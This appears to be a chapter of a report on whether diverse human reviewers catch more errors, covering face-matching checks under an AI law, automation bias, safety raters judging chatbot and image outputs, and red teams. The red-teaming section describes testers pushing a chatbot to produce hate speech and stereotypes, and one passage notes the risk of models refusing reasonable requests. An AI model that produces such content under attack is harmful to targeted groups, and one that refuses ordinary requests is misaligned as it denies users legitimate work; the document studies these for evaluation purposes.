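A weaker reviewer can also be a useful partner. Suppose C catches 20% of false matches with older faces and 40% with younger ones, or 30% overall, which is much less than A catches. A and C together catch 68%, slightly more than two reviewers like A.

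The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a more general result of this kind in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their theorem, problem solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that for any solution short of the best, some solver can improve it, and that the pool of solvers is large. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the individually best solvers, because the best solvers tend to resemble each other and get stuck on the same solutions.

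In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that someone can always improve an imperfect solution, so a group that includes every kind of solver can't get stuck, while the group of "best" solvers amounts to copies of one person who can get stuck. The football club has no reason to assume that one of its reviewers would notice any given false match. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement once somebody finds it, but a reviewer who objects to a match may be wrong, and her colleague may have no way to tell.

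### One objection or two

A and B catch 84% of false matches only if one objection is enough to stop the stewards. Article 14(5) ensures this by requiring both people to confirm the match before anyone acts. If the club could act unless both reviewers objected, the mixed pair would do worse than two As, stopping only 16% of false matches instead of 34%.

This reversal happens because, for any two reviewers, the share of false matches that at least one catches plus the share that both catch equals the sum of their individual detection rates. A and B each catch 50%, so the two shares add up to 100%. If a mixed pair catches more false matches under one escalation rule, it therefore catches correspondingly fewer under the other.

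The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. For the club, a false alarm is a correct match that a reviewer rejects, which lets a banned supporter in. Psychologists who study face matching often use the term for the opposite mistake, accepting two different people as the same. Reviewers who make different mistakes will also reject different correct matches, and a single objection stops a match even when it is correct.

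Realistic error rates show how much this can matter. In Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, volunteers working alone recognised about 79% of the pairs of photographs that showed different people. They wrongly rejected 15% of the pairs that showed the same person. Suppose the club's reviewers do equally well, their errors are unrelated, and the software reports 100 matches, of which 40 are false:

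| Who decides | False matches the club acts on, of 40 | Correct matches the club drops, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, one objection stops action | 2 | 17 |
| Two reviewers, both must object to stop action | 15 | 1 |

Under the Act's rule, the club turns away six fewer innocent people but admits eight more banned supporters. The club may think this a bad trade-off, but the Act gives priority to the person at the gate. If the two reviewers made the same errors, either rule would give the figures in the row for one reviewer.

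### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People recognise their friends easily but are much worse at comparing photographs of strangers. Carragher and Hancock report that average accuracy in laboratory tests is often between 60% and 90%, even with good photographs side by side and no time limit. Professional experience doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, cite a 1997 study of supermarket cashiers checking photo credit cards, whose accuracy fell as low as 50% when shoppers presented someone else's card.

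Carragher and Hancock tested how much a second opinion helps. In their first experiment, 113 adults in the United States judged the same 80 pairs of photographs three times in one session, using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers then averaged answers, either from different people or from the same person in different rounds:

| Answers averaged | Same person | Different people |
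|---|---|---|
| Two | 82.8% correct | 84.9% correct |
| Three | 84.0% correct | 88.5% correct |

Single answers in the first two rounds were about 81.4% correct. Averaging two people's answers raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and averaging one person's two answers raised it by 1.4. So about two-fifths of the benefit of using two people came from having a second answer, and the rest came from asking someone else. In another experiment, participants waited about a week between rounds, but their repeated answers were no more useful.

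Repeating the question helped because people were inconsistent. Over three rounds, they changed their answers at least once on 36% of the pairs that showed different people. A club that can't find a second reviewer would gain a little by asking the first one to look again, although that wouldn't satisfy Article 14(5).

Different people's ratings had a correlation of about 0.54, compared with about 0.7 for one person's ratings in different rounds. Two accurate reviewers agree mostly because both are right, so the 0.54 doesn't mean that people shared half their errors. At the error rates in the football example, the same-or-different answers of two people with unrelated errors would still have a correlation of about 0.4.

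Averaging also differs from the rule in the Act. Under averaging, a reviewer who is certain that two photographs match can outweigh a doubtful colleague, whereas Article 14(5) lets the doubtful colleague block the match. For pairs that showed different people, averaging two people's answers raised accuracy from about 75% to 80%. The Act's rule would catch at least as many false matches as averaging, but it would also reject more correct ones. This is because an average can't fall on the "different" side unless at least one person's answer does.

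Dowsett and Burton had pairs of students discuss each decision. Pairs were more accurate than individuals in all their comparisons, and having an experimenter present didn't help people working alone. On an easier test, the pairs scored 93.9%, while the better member of each pair had scored 90.6% alone, a difference that chance could explain. The pairs may have done well on this test mainly by adopting the stronger member's answers. On a harder test, the pairs scored 86.7% and the better members 80.6% alone, a difference too large to put down to chance, so working in pairs helped the stronger members too.

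The word "separately" in Article 14(5) seems to rule out reaching a joint decision through discussion. This needn't make the check less accurate. Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) compared pairs who discussed their answers to pairs who answered separately and had their answers averaged. Both kinds of pair did better than individuals, with no difference between them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, individuals scored 0.86 and pairs who discussed their answers scored 0.91.

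*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) reports that choosing people by their scores on face tests brought surprisingly modest gains in accuracy on a realistic task, and that combining team members' decisions improved accuracy further.

False matches at a stadium may be harder to catch than the ones in these tests. Software reports a match when it rates two faces as similar, and Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) point out in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that similar features may mislead people and algorithms. They cite a study in which people compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had selected, and answered correctly less than 70% of the time. The man in the queue probably resembles the banned supporter in age, sex and race, and that resemblance could mislead both the software and the two reviewers.

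### Reviewers of different races

Two reviewers might struggle with different faces because people are generally worse at identifying faces of races other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *Three‐level meta‐analysis of the other‐race bias in facial identification* (Lee and Penrod, 2022) combined results from 159 articles and found a moderate effect. People correctly identified fewer faces of another race and made more false identifications of them.

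The evidence for the other-race effect is strongest for remembering faces. According to *Investigating the other race effect* (2023), researchers have only more recently found the effect when people compare two faces in front of them, as the club's reviewers do. Several of those studies didn't test participants of both races on faces of both races, which makes it hard to tell whether participants struggled because of their own race or because one set of photographs was harder.

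If the effect holds for matching, a White reviewer and a Black reviewer would resemble A and B, but with much smaller differences. When two kinds of false match are equally common, and two reviewers have opposite strengths, the advantage of a mixed pair over a uniform one is

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

where *a* is a reviewer's detection rate on the kind she is good at and *b* is her rate on the other. For A and B, with rates of 80% and 20%, the advantage is 18 percentage points. With rates of 80% and 70%, it is half a point. Because the difference is squared, reviewers who differ moderately add very little to the total.

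Mixed-race pairs of reviewers can still change who bears the errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of false matches that involve supporters of their own race and 70% of the others. Two White reviewers would together miss 4% of false matches involving White supporters and 9% of those involving Black supporters, and stewards would wrongly turn those supporters away. One White and one Black reviewer would together miss 6% for both groups.

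The mixed pair could even catch fewer false matches overall. If only one false match in ten involved a Black supporter, two White reviewers would catch 95.5% and the mixed pair 94%. The club could then justify choosing the mixed pair on grounds of fairness, but not by claiming that it finds more errors.

Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole (2023), in *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification*, report that combining people's decisions substantially improves face identification when the other-race effect is a problem. Two people of the same race can also correct each other's errors, so this benefit alone is not evidence that partners should be of different races.

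### Keeping the answers separate

A second reviewer adds less if she knows her colleague's answer. If she always follows it, the pair catches only the errors the colleague would have caught alone, whatever her skill or background. Even if she follows it much less often, the pair can miss errors she would have caught on her own.

Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to compare. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a human or a computer. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information.

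| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels had no clear effect on how well volunteers could tell matching faces from different ones, but they changed how readily volunteers called two faces the same, by as much as a full step on the seven-point scale. Human and computer labels had almost identical effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than computers' ability.

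Under Article 14(5), the second reviewer's answer matters only if the first has confirmed the match, because an objection from the first would already have stopped the stewards. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, it is therefore always "same person", the label that makes people more likely to accept a false match. At the rates Howard and colleagues measured, two reviewers who saw no labels and made unrelated errors would both accept 3.6% of false matches (0.19 × 0.19). If the second saw the first one's answer, they would both accept 4.8% (0.19 × 0.25), about a third more.

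The club can hide one reviewer's answer from the other, but both will usually know that the software has reported a match, since that is why they are looking at the faces. If knowing this raises each reviewer's error rate to 25%, they will both accept 6.3% of false matches. The effect could be stronger in practice, because real software is right more often than these labels were. It was consistent across volunteers of different ages, genders and races, so choosing a mixed pair wouldn't prevent it. Adding invented non-matches to the alerts, as the supermarket chain does with job applications, could help by giving reviewers a reason to doubt each alert.

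Automation bias can persist when a second person is added, even if both people have reliable information in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared 48 two-person crews of students with 48 students working alone in a flight simulation. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students had to keep an aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

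On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people had checked each instruction separately, with unrelated errors, and either could have stopped it, they would have followed only about 1.8 of the six on average.

Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. These results are discouraging for providers that hope to meet Article 14's requirement on automation bias with an on-screen reminder.

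One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The simulation also made it easy to leave the work to the other person. The "pilot" pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped to monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, and nobody recorded the co-pilot's own judgment about each instruction.

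Pairs in the face-matching experiments had no automated advice, and their only task was to compare the faces. The club's reviewers have an equally clear task but, like the crews, they also have a machine's answer. No experiment described here tested two people separately checking real matches from face recognition software.

The value of the second check therefore depends largely on how deployers interpret "separately". Two confirmations in a log could come from two careful comparisons, or from a steward who clicked "confirm" because the camera operator already had. The club could help distinguish these cases by recording when each reviewer opened the photographs and whether the other's answer was visible. The draft European standard's part on reviewers' independence may eventually settle some of these details.

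### Shared errors among AI engineers

Researchers can measure whether people from the same demographic group make the same mistakes. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did so in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 AI engineers, most of whom were students at a university machine learning bootcamp and 60 of whom were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The researchers then used the programs to predict the scores of 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew.

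This gave them 8.2 million predictions to compare with the truth. To test for discrimination, they also changed only the gender in a person's details and checked whether the prediction changed. They found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who had shown little implicit bias on a psychological test.

But engineers from the same demographic group, particularly those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people, so averaging their predictions preserved many of the errors. A man's and a woman's programs were about equally accurate but wrong about different people, so averaging their predictions improved the result.

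The benefit follows from the mathematics of averages. If two programs have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two programs reduces the variance by a quarter if their correlation is 0.5, and by half if it is zero. The 0.5 is an invented example, because Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary does not give the size of the correlations. The practical gain from mixing genders could therefore be large or small.

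This is the best evidence here that demographic diversity can reduce shared errors, and it doesn't depend on women being better or fairer engineers. The evidence is weaker for race, because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The engineers were also building systems rather than overseeing them. The experiment didn't test whether men and women overlook the same harmful outputs.

Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone makes. Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the training data. If a dataset leads every engineer's program to underestimate women by five points, the average of a man's and a woman's programs will do the same. Engineers who received more representative data produced less biased programs, partly because they also worked harder. A simple reminder about bias made programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation.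 Technical advice on correcting the data reduced bias among engineers who understood and followed it, though most didn't.

If a company wants less biased software, improving its data would be a more promising first step than diversifying its team. A more diverse team could still help with the remaining errors.

### What developers say about mixed teams

Developers often credit diversity with more than this. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on interviews and questionnaires from 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. Participants said that people with varied backgrounds recognise potential bias earlier. One said that having a deaf colleague led the team to reconsider its interaction design and treat accessibility as a basic design question. Others recalled that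 mixed-gender teams had noticed when a system's logic treated men's experience as the default.

de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, list "Homogeneous Team Composition" among six warning signs that a project may produce unfair software. The two papers describe the same four projects, interview dates and mix of participants, so they evidently draw on the same 25 people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The paper on warning signs adds observations of the company's online discussions and some project documents.

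These accounts help explain how diversity might work. A deaf colleague can know from daily life that a design will fail, while hearing colleagues might not think to ask whether it will. This difference in knowledge could produce the large gaps in detection that make a mixed pair valuable. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all the engineers had the same task, and nobody had an obvious advantage from personal experience of using the finished product.

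But the interviews can't show how many more problems a mixed team finds, because participants can't recall a bias that everybody missed, and the researchers didn't compare mixed teams with uniform teams working on the same system. Participants may also have been especially inclined to value diversity, since the researchers recruited them partly through recommendations from colleagues and sought out people from underrepresented groups.

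The company could test its developers' impression by giving mixed and uniform teams the same prototype with known faults and recording which faults several members of the same team missed.

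## Diverse raters judging whether AI output is safe

Planting known faults works only if someone can say in advance what counts as a fault. Companies that build chatbots and image generators often can't, so they pay raters to judge whether outputs are safe. Usually three to five raters see each output and either answer yes or no or give a score, for example from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). A rule then combines their answers into one verdict, which the company can use to test or train its model.

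Suppose someone asks a chatbot to name a pub quiz team, and it suggests a phrase that is an old insult for Roma people. Ten raters score the answer for harm. Three know the phrase and give it a 4, while the other seven see a harmless joke and give it a 0. By majority vote the answer is safe, and if the company keeps only that verdict, it has no record of the three objections. The average score is 1.2, so the answer is unsafe if the company's threshold is 1 and safe if it is 2. If one objection were enough, the answer would be unsafe.

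If only 30% of people know the phrase, hiring more raters from the same population makes the majority vote worse. Those who know it will form a majority on 16% of randomly chosen panels of five, but on only 2% of panels of 25.

### The DICES dataset

To study such disagreements, researchers need to keep every rater's answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more balanced of its two collections, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation, and recorded each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. The other collection has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in the United States and India.

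Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If the experts were right, the majority vote of a deliberately diverse pool missed about 105 unsafe conversations.

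This doesn't show that diverse raters do worse than similar ones, because there was no uniform pool to compare them with. The majority rule also hides any harm that only a minority recognises. Some of the questions covered matters such as promoting brands or celebrities, which the people who write a company's rules would notice but many others wouldn't consider unsafe.

### Which groups differ, and about what

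In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues applied the method to AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains ratings from 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The raters fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, five ethnic categories and three generations: Gen Z (18 to 27), millennials (28 to 43) and Gen X (44 and over). Each rater judged about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that had produced them, and scored each image twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they expected others to find it.

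The table gives the chance that a rater from the first group scores an image higher than a rater from the second, where 50% would mean no difference:

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters above White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z above Gen X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These gaps are small, and they narrow when people judge on behalf of others. But small average gaps could hide large disagreements about particular images, so Rastogi and colleagues also ran a simulation. For each image, they formed one panel from five responses by a single group, such as South Asian raters, and another from five responses by everyone else. They then checked whether each panel's average exceeded a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that one panel flagged and the other passed in at least half the repetitions.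 Both panels had five members, so any difference came from who was on them.

| Raters compared | Biased images (450) | Sexually explicit images (300) | Violent images (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women flagged more | Women flagged more | Women flagged more |
| Ethnic groups | South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that others passed | South Asian raters flagged several more | South Asian and Black raters flagged several more |
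| Generations | Gen Z flagged more | No large difference | No large difference |

Ethnic groups differed most over bias, where each of the three groups flagged about 6% of the images that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 biased images that the others flagged. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers took theirs from a public challenge to produce harmful pictures. They also favoured images on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed with each other or with the submitter.

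Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. This would fit women having a lower threshold for objecting, like the more suspicious loan officer in the first section. A company could get much the same result by lowering the threshold for all raters. A lower threshold explains the ethnic differences less well. Latinx raters are the clearest example, since Rastogi and colleagues report extra flags from them only for bias.

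### What raters were thinking

The DIVE raters also left 5,372 written comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Just a strange pic*. Some comments directly explain the differences over bias, such as complaints about an image that showed only Black men as murderers. Many comments gave reasons outside the study's categories of bias, sexual content and violence. Fear came up 233 times, sometimes about images that raters had marked as harmless. Some raters took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, and others judged the prompt instead of the picture. Raters can therefore disagree because they are answering different questions. A third of the raters wrote no comments, so it is unknown whether they reasoned in the same way.

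Wang and colleagues tested whether the gaps arise because people react more strongly to pictures of their own group. They used the difference between each rater's scores for harm to themselves and harm to others. On average, the two scores were 0.155 points closer together for women than for men, and 0.140 points closer after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images. The corresponding difference between White raters and everyone else was 0.071 points, and 0.074 without 200 images related to race and nationality. These results give little support to demographic matching, the practice of assigning outputs about a group to raters who belong to it.

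### How much group membership explains

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) asked whether it also matters where raters come from. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets, including DICES and DIVE, that recorded both raters' demographics and their countries.

They analysed each dataset with a multilevel regression, a statistical model that separates several sources of disagreement at once. For scores on a scale, it has this form:

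$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top \mathbf{D}_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*H* is the score that rater *i* gives item *j*, and β₀ is the baseline score. **D** contains the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, and **β** is how much each one raises or lowers the score. The term *u* is how strict the rater is, *v* is how harmful raters in general find the item, and ε is the remaining variation, such as one person's reaction to one picture. The researchers first ran the model without **D** to see how much raters varied in strictness. They then added **D** and measured how much of that variation it accounted for.

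In DIVE, the first step divides the variation in scores like this:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the rater is | 0.36 | 21% |
| How harmful the image seems | 0.33 | 19% |
| The topic | 0.05 | 3% |
| Everything else | 0.97 | 57% |

Adding gender, age and ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 8.9%, which is only about 2% of all the variation in scores. Across the eight datasets, adding demographics reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average.

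Saakyan and colleagues repeated the analysis with cultural zones, which are sets of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe. These reduced the variance by 5.08% on average. Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets, so culture and demographics don't measure exactly the same thing. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because its raters all lived in one of two English-speaking countries.

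Individuals differ more than groups do. In DIVE, women scored images 0.25 points higher on average than men of the same age group and ethnicity. But raters of the same gender, age group and ethnicity typically differed from their own group's average by about 0.57 points. If strictness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen man will be stricter than an otherwise similar woman about 38% of the time.

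However, the model gives each group the same shift, up or down, on every item, so it can't capture group differences that vary by item. If two groups were equally strict on average but objected to completely different images, demographics would explain nothing in this model, and the disagreement would end up in ε. Yet mixing the groups would reduce shared errors most in this situation, as it did for the two reviewers who were good at different faces.

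Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this definition. One commenter asked how many decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called the comment offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

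The 10% figure depends heavily on the threshold, and falls to about 3% when the required probability is 70% instead of 50%. One reason is that some quadrants had only three raters for an item. If two of the three object and the other quadrants clearly don't, the item passes the lower threshold but not the higher one, so two unusually strict raters can make an item look culturally sensitive.

### Who is right when groups disagree

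Saakyan and colleagues count it as a false negative, or missed harm, when a rater pool passes a culturally sensitive item. This assumes the one quadrant that objected was right. If the others were right, the objection was a false alarm, and we can't tell from the ratings who was right.

Which raters look more reliable can depend on whose answers are used as the standard. If Aroyo and colleagues' experts are the standard, the diverse crowd looks careless. Rastogi and colleagues instead used the most common answer among their diverse raters. By that standard, both the raters trained in safety policy and two automated filters missed many biased images. The researchers didn't record the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether training or identity explains the difference.

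Comparisons between groups also depend on who supplies the right answers. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used the DIVE ratings to measure whether a group reliably gave higher scores to worse violations, and whether it scored unsafe images higher than safe ones. When the trained raters supplied the right answers, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure, though about as well as others on the second. When the rest of the crowd supplied them, Black groups did worst on both. A company that kept only its most "responsive" raters would therefore lose different people depending on whose answers it used, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude anyone.

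Evidence can settle some disagreements. The company in the quiz example could show the other seven raters where the phrase comes from and ask them again. If the seven change their minds, the three objectors knew something the others didn't, and it makes sense to say the three detected a harm. An explanation is less likely to resolve the dispute about the Catholic Church, because both sides probably understood the comment and disagreed about whether people should be free to make it.

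In disputes of that kind, the affected group's view should arguably count for more. The harm an insult does depends partly on how its targets take it, and people who aren't its targets lose nothing by calling it safe. This is a good reason to give Roma raters extra weight on insults to Roma people, but it is an argument from fairness.

It also requires the company to work out who is affected, and a rater's country is a poor guide to that. Another culturally sensitive comment congratulated Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it hateful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries. The comment most threatens gay Ugandans, whose views neither figure measures. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that always siding with whoever objects could lead to censorship and to models that refuse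 reasonable requests.

### When a diverse pool would detect more

Suppose that the company has settled the question of correctness and the insult is a real harm. As with the football club's two reviewers, whether a diverse panel catches it depends on the escalation rule. Say that 80% of Roma raters recognise the insult but only 10% of other people do, that every rater wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers, and that raters judge independently. For a panel of five, these invented rates give:

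| Objections needed | Insult caught, no Roma rater | Insult caught, one Roma rater | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 87% | 41% |
| Two | 8% | 29% | 8% |
| Three (majority) | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Under majority voting, a diverse panel would still miss the insult 96% of the time. If one objection is enough to flag an answer, including the Roma rater more than doubles the detection rate without adding false alarms. But the panel would then flag 41% of acceptable answers, so the company would need a second review to identify the false alarms.

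The difference between 80% and 10% is also much larger than the average gaps in DIVE. Benefits of this size are plausible for coded insults and stereotypes, where some people have knowledge that others lack. Mixing ages would probably achieve little for violent images, where the generations barely differed.

None of these studies compared a diverse panel with a uniform one on harms that someone had confirmed in advance. In Rastogi and colleagues' simulation, a panel of five people from one group flagged the extra images, and the mixed panel passed them. This shows that a mixed panel without South Asian raters can pass images that South Asian raters would flag, but not that adding one South Asian rater would change the average enough to matter. The five publications share an author, Lora Aroyo of Google, and four of them use the DIVE ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five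 independent results would be.

### Individuals, guidelines and spokespersons

Some researchers think companies should focus less on group membership and more on individual raters and clear guidelines. The regression results support the focus on individuals, since demographics explained less than 10% of the variation in DIVE raters' strictness. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which raters' moral values or rating habits predicted their judgments better than demographics did. They still recommend recruiting by demographics and culture, because asking people their age costs much less than measuring their values.

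Guidelines can also share one group's knowledge with all raters. Once they list the quiz team's name as an insult, any careful rater can catch it. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may already happen. Black groups agreed less with the crowd's judgments than any other groups did, but this was not true of their agreement with the trained raters, possibly because the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised people.

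However, guidelines only help with harms that someone has already noticed, and the DIVE comments contain many that the standard categories leave out. A company could use varied raters to find these gaps and then train all its raters on them. This would work for insults and stereotypes, but for the comment about the Catholic Church, the company would have to decide whose values its guidelines should follow.

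Recruiting by group also tempts companies to treat a rater as the group's spokesperson, though members of the same group often disagree. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, DIVE raters as a whole scored 0.24. Black Gen Z raters, who agreed most among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, scored only 0.33. Each of the 30 groups supplied about one rating per image, so the apparent view of a group such as Latinx Gen Z women on a particular image is usually one person's opinion.

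The categories are also broad. Rastogi and colleagues drew their "East Asian" raters from a recruitment website's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, so an Iranian and a Korean could be in the same group. All the raters spoke fluent English and had agreed to look at harmful content, which probably excluded some of the people most upset by such images.

Researchers have also tested whether AI models can answer on behalf of a group. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model to rate images from the perspective of, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X. The correlation between its scores and the real group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23. But the instructions that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, which the other instructions did not, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with identity. Saakyan and colleagues tried four fairly small models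 as stand-ins for raters from the four cultural quadrants. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a program that answered "unsafe" every time.

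## Red teams that include the people at risk

The ten raters in the quiz example could object to the team name only because someone had asked the chatbot for one. A red team tries to think of such requests before the public does. Its members pick a kind of harm, write requests that might produce it, rephrase them when the system resists, and record the answers. Someone then judges which answers break the rules, and developers try to fix the system. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games. The team was called "red" because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union.

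A tester's experience can affect both which requests she thinks to try and whether she recognises the harm in the answers. Someone who doesn't know an insult for Roma people is unlikely to test for it, and would probably miss it if it came up by chance. Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in social media companies, which first relied on their own engineers and other employees to identify harmful content and often underestimated the harms that women and ethnic and sexual minorities faced.

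### The STAR experiment

The fullest controlled test of this idea so far comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study. In January 2024, 225 people attacked a chatbot and 286 people judged the resulting conversations. Most participants did both, so there were 313 in all, all US residents. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging 16 turns each.

Software generated the instructions for each conversation from a template. The instructions specified which rule the tester should make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. The tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers planned for half of the attacks on each group to be carried out by its members and half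 by other people.

The instructions had a large effect on what testers looked for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from STAR and two earlier exercises by theme. About 25% of the STAR conversations fell into a cluster on gender and race bias, compared with 4% from an exercise by the AI company Anthropic and 1% from a public contest at the DEFCON hacking conference. Testers in the earlier exercises had more freedom and concentrated on other topics, such as crime and passwords. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations with AI attackers that the wording of instructions also affects how often attacks succeed.

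Instructions that named combinations of race and gender exposed a fault in the chatbot. It was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it was more likely to produce them about some groups of women of colour. A team that tested one characteristic at a time might have missed this, whoever its members were.

Two annotators then judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. For attacks on a group, the researchers used demographic matching, so both annotators normally belonged to that group. If their ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

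Arbitration preserves the reasons behind a minority view. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and whether a disclaimer excuses an offensive answer. Arbitrators usually agreed in part with both sides. But the rule for calling an arbitrator misses some important disagreements. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, so two annotators could reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration. The researchers judged arbitration by reading the explanations, and did not test whether it led to better verdicts than a vote.

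### Judging harm and provoking it

To see whether matching mattered, the researchers also had people from outside the targeted group judge some of the conversations. The results differ for judging and attacking. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two kinds of participant did not really differ:

| | Members of the targeted group | Others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
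| **Judging:** said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| **Judging:** said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| **Attacking:** made it break the rule in the instructions | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| **Attacking:** made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

For the two rules combined, members said the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of cases, and others said so in 39%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, which conflicts with its tables.) When the rules are taken separately, only the difference on hate speech is statistically significant.

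Group members could have flagged more hate speech because they recognised it better or because they objected more readily. The explanations suggest that members and non-members were partly looking for different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while non-members more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass. Objecting more readily would not by itself produce that pattern. However, the pattern comes from the researchers' reading of a sample of explanations, and STAR had no independent record of which conversations were harmful. If the affected group's judgment has priority, as Weidinger and colleagues argue it should, its members are right by definition.

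Recognising emotions in people's posts offers a better test, because the writers know what they felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' answers with the writers' own. Annotators who were demographically similar to the writer typically found 60% of the emotions, while others found 56%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of their answers that were correct. Similarity can therefore improve recognition without adding many mistakes, but the gain was small, and recognising sadness in a post is a different skill from recognising hate speech.

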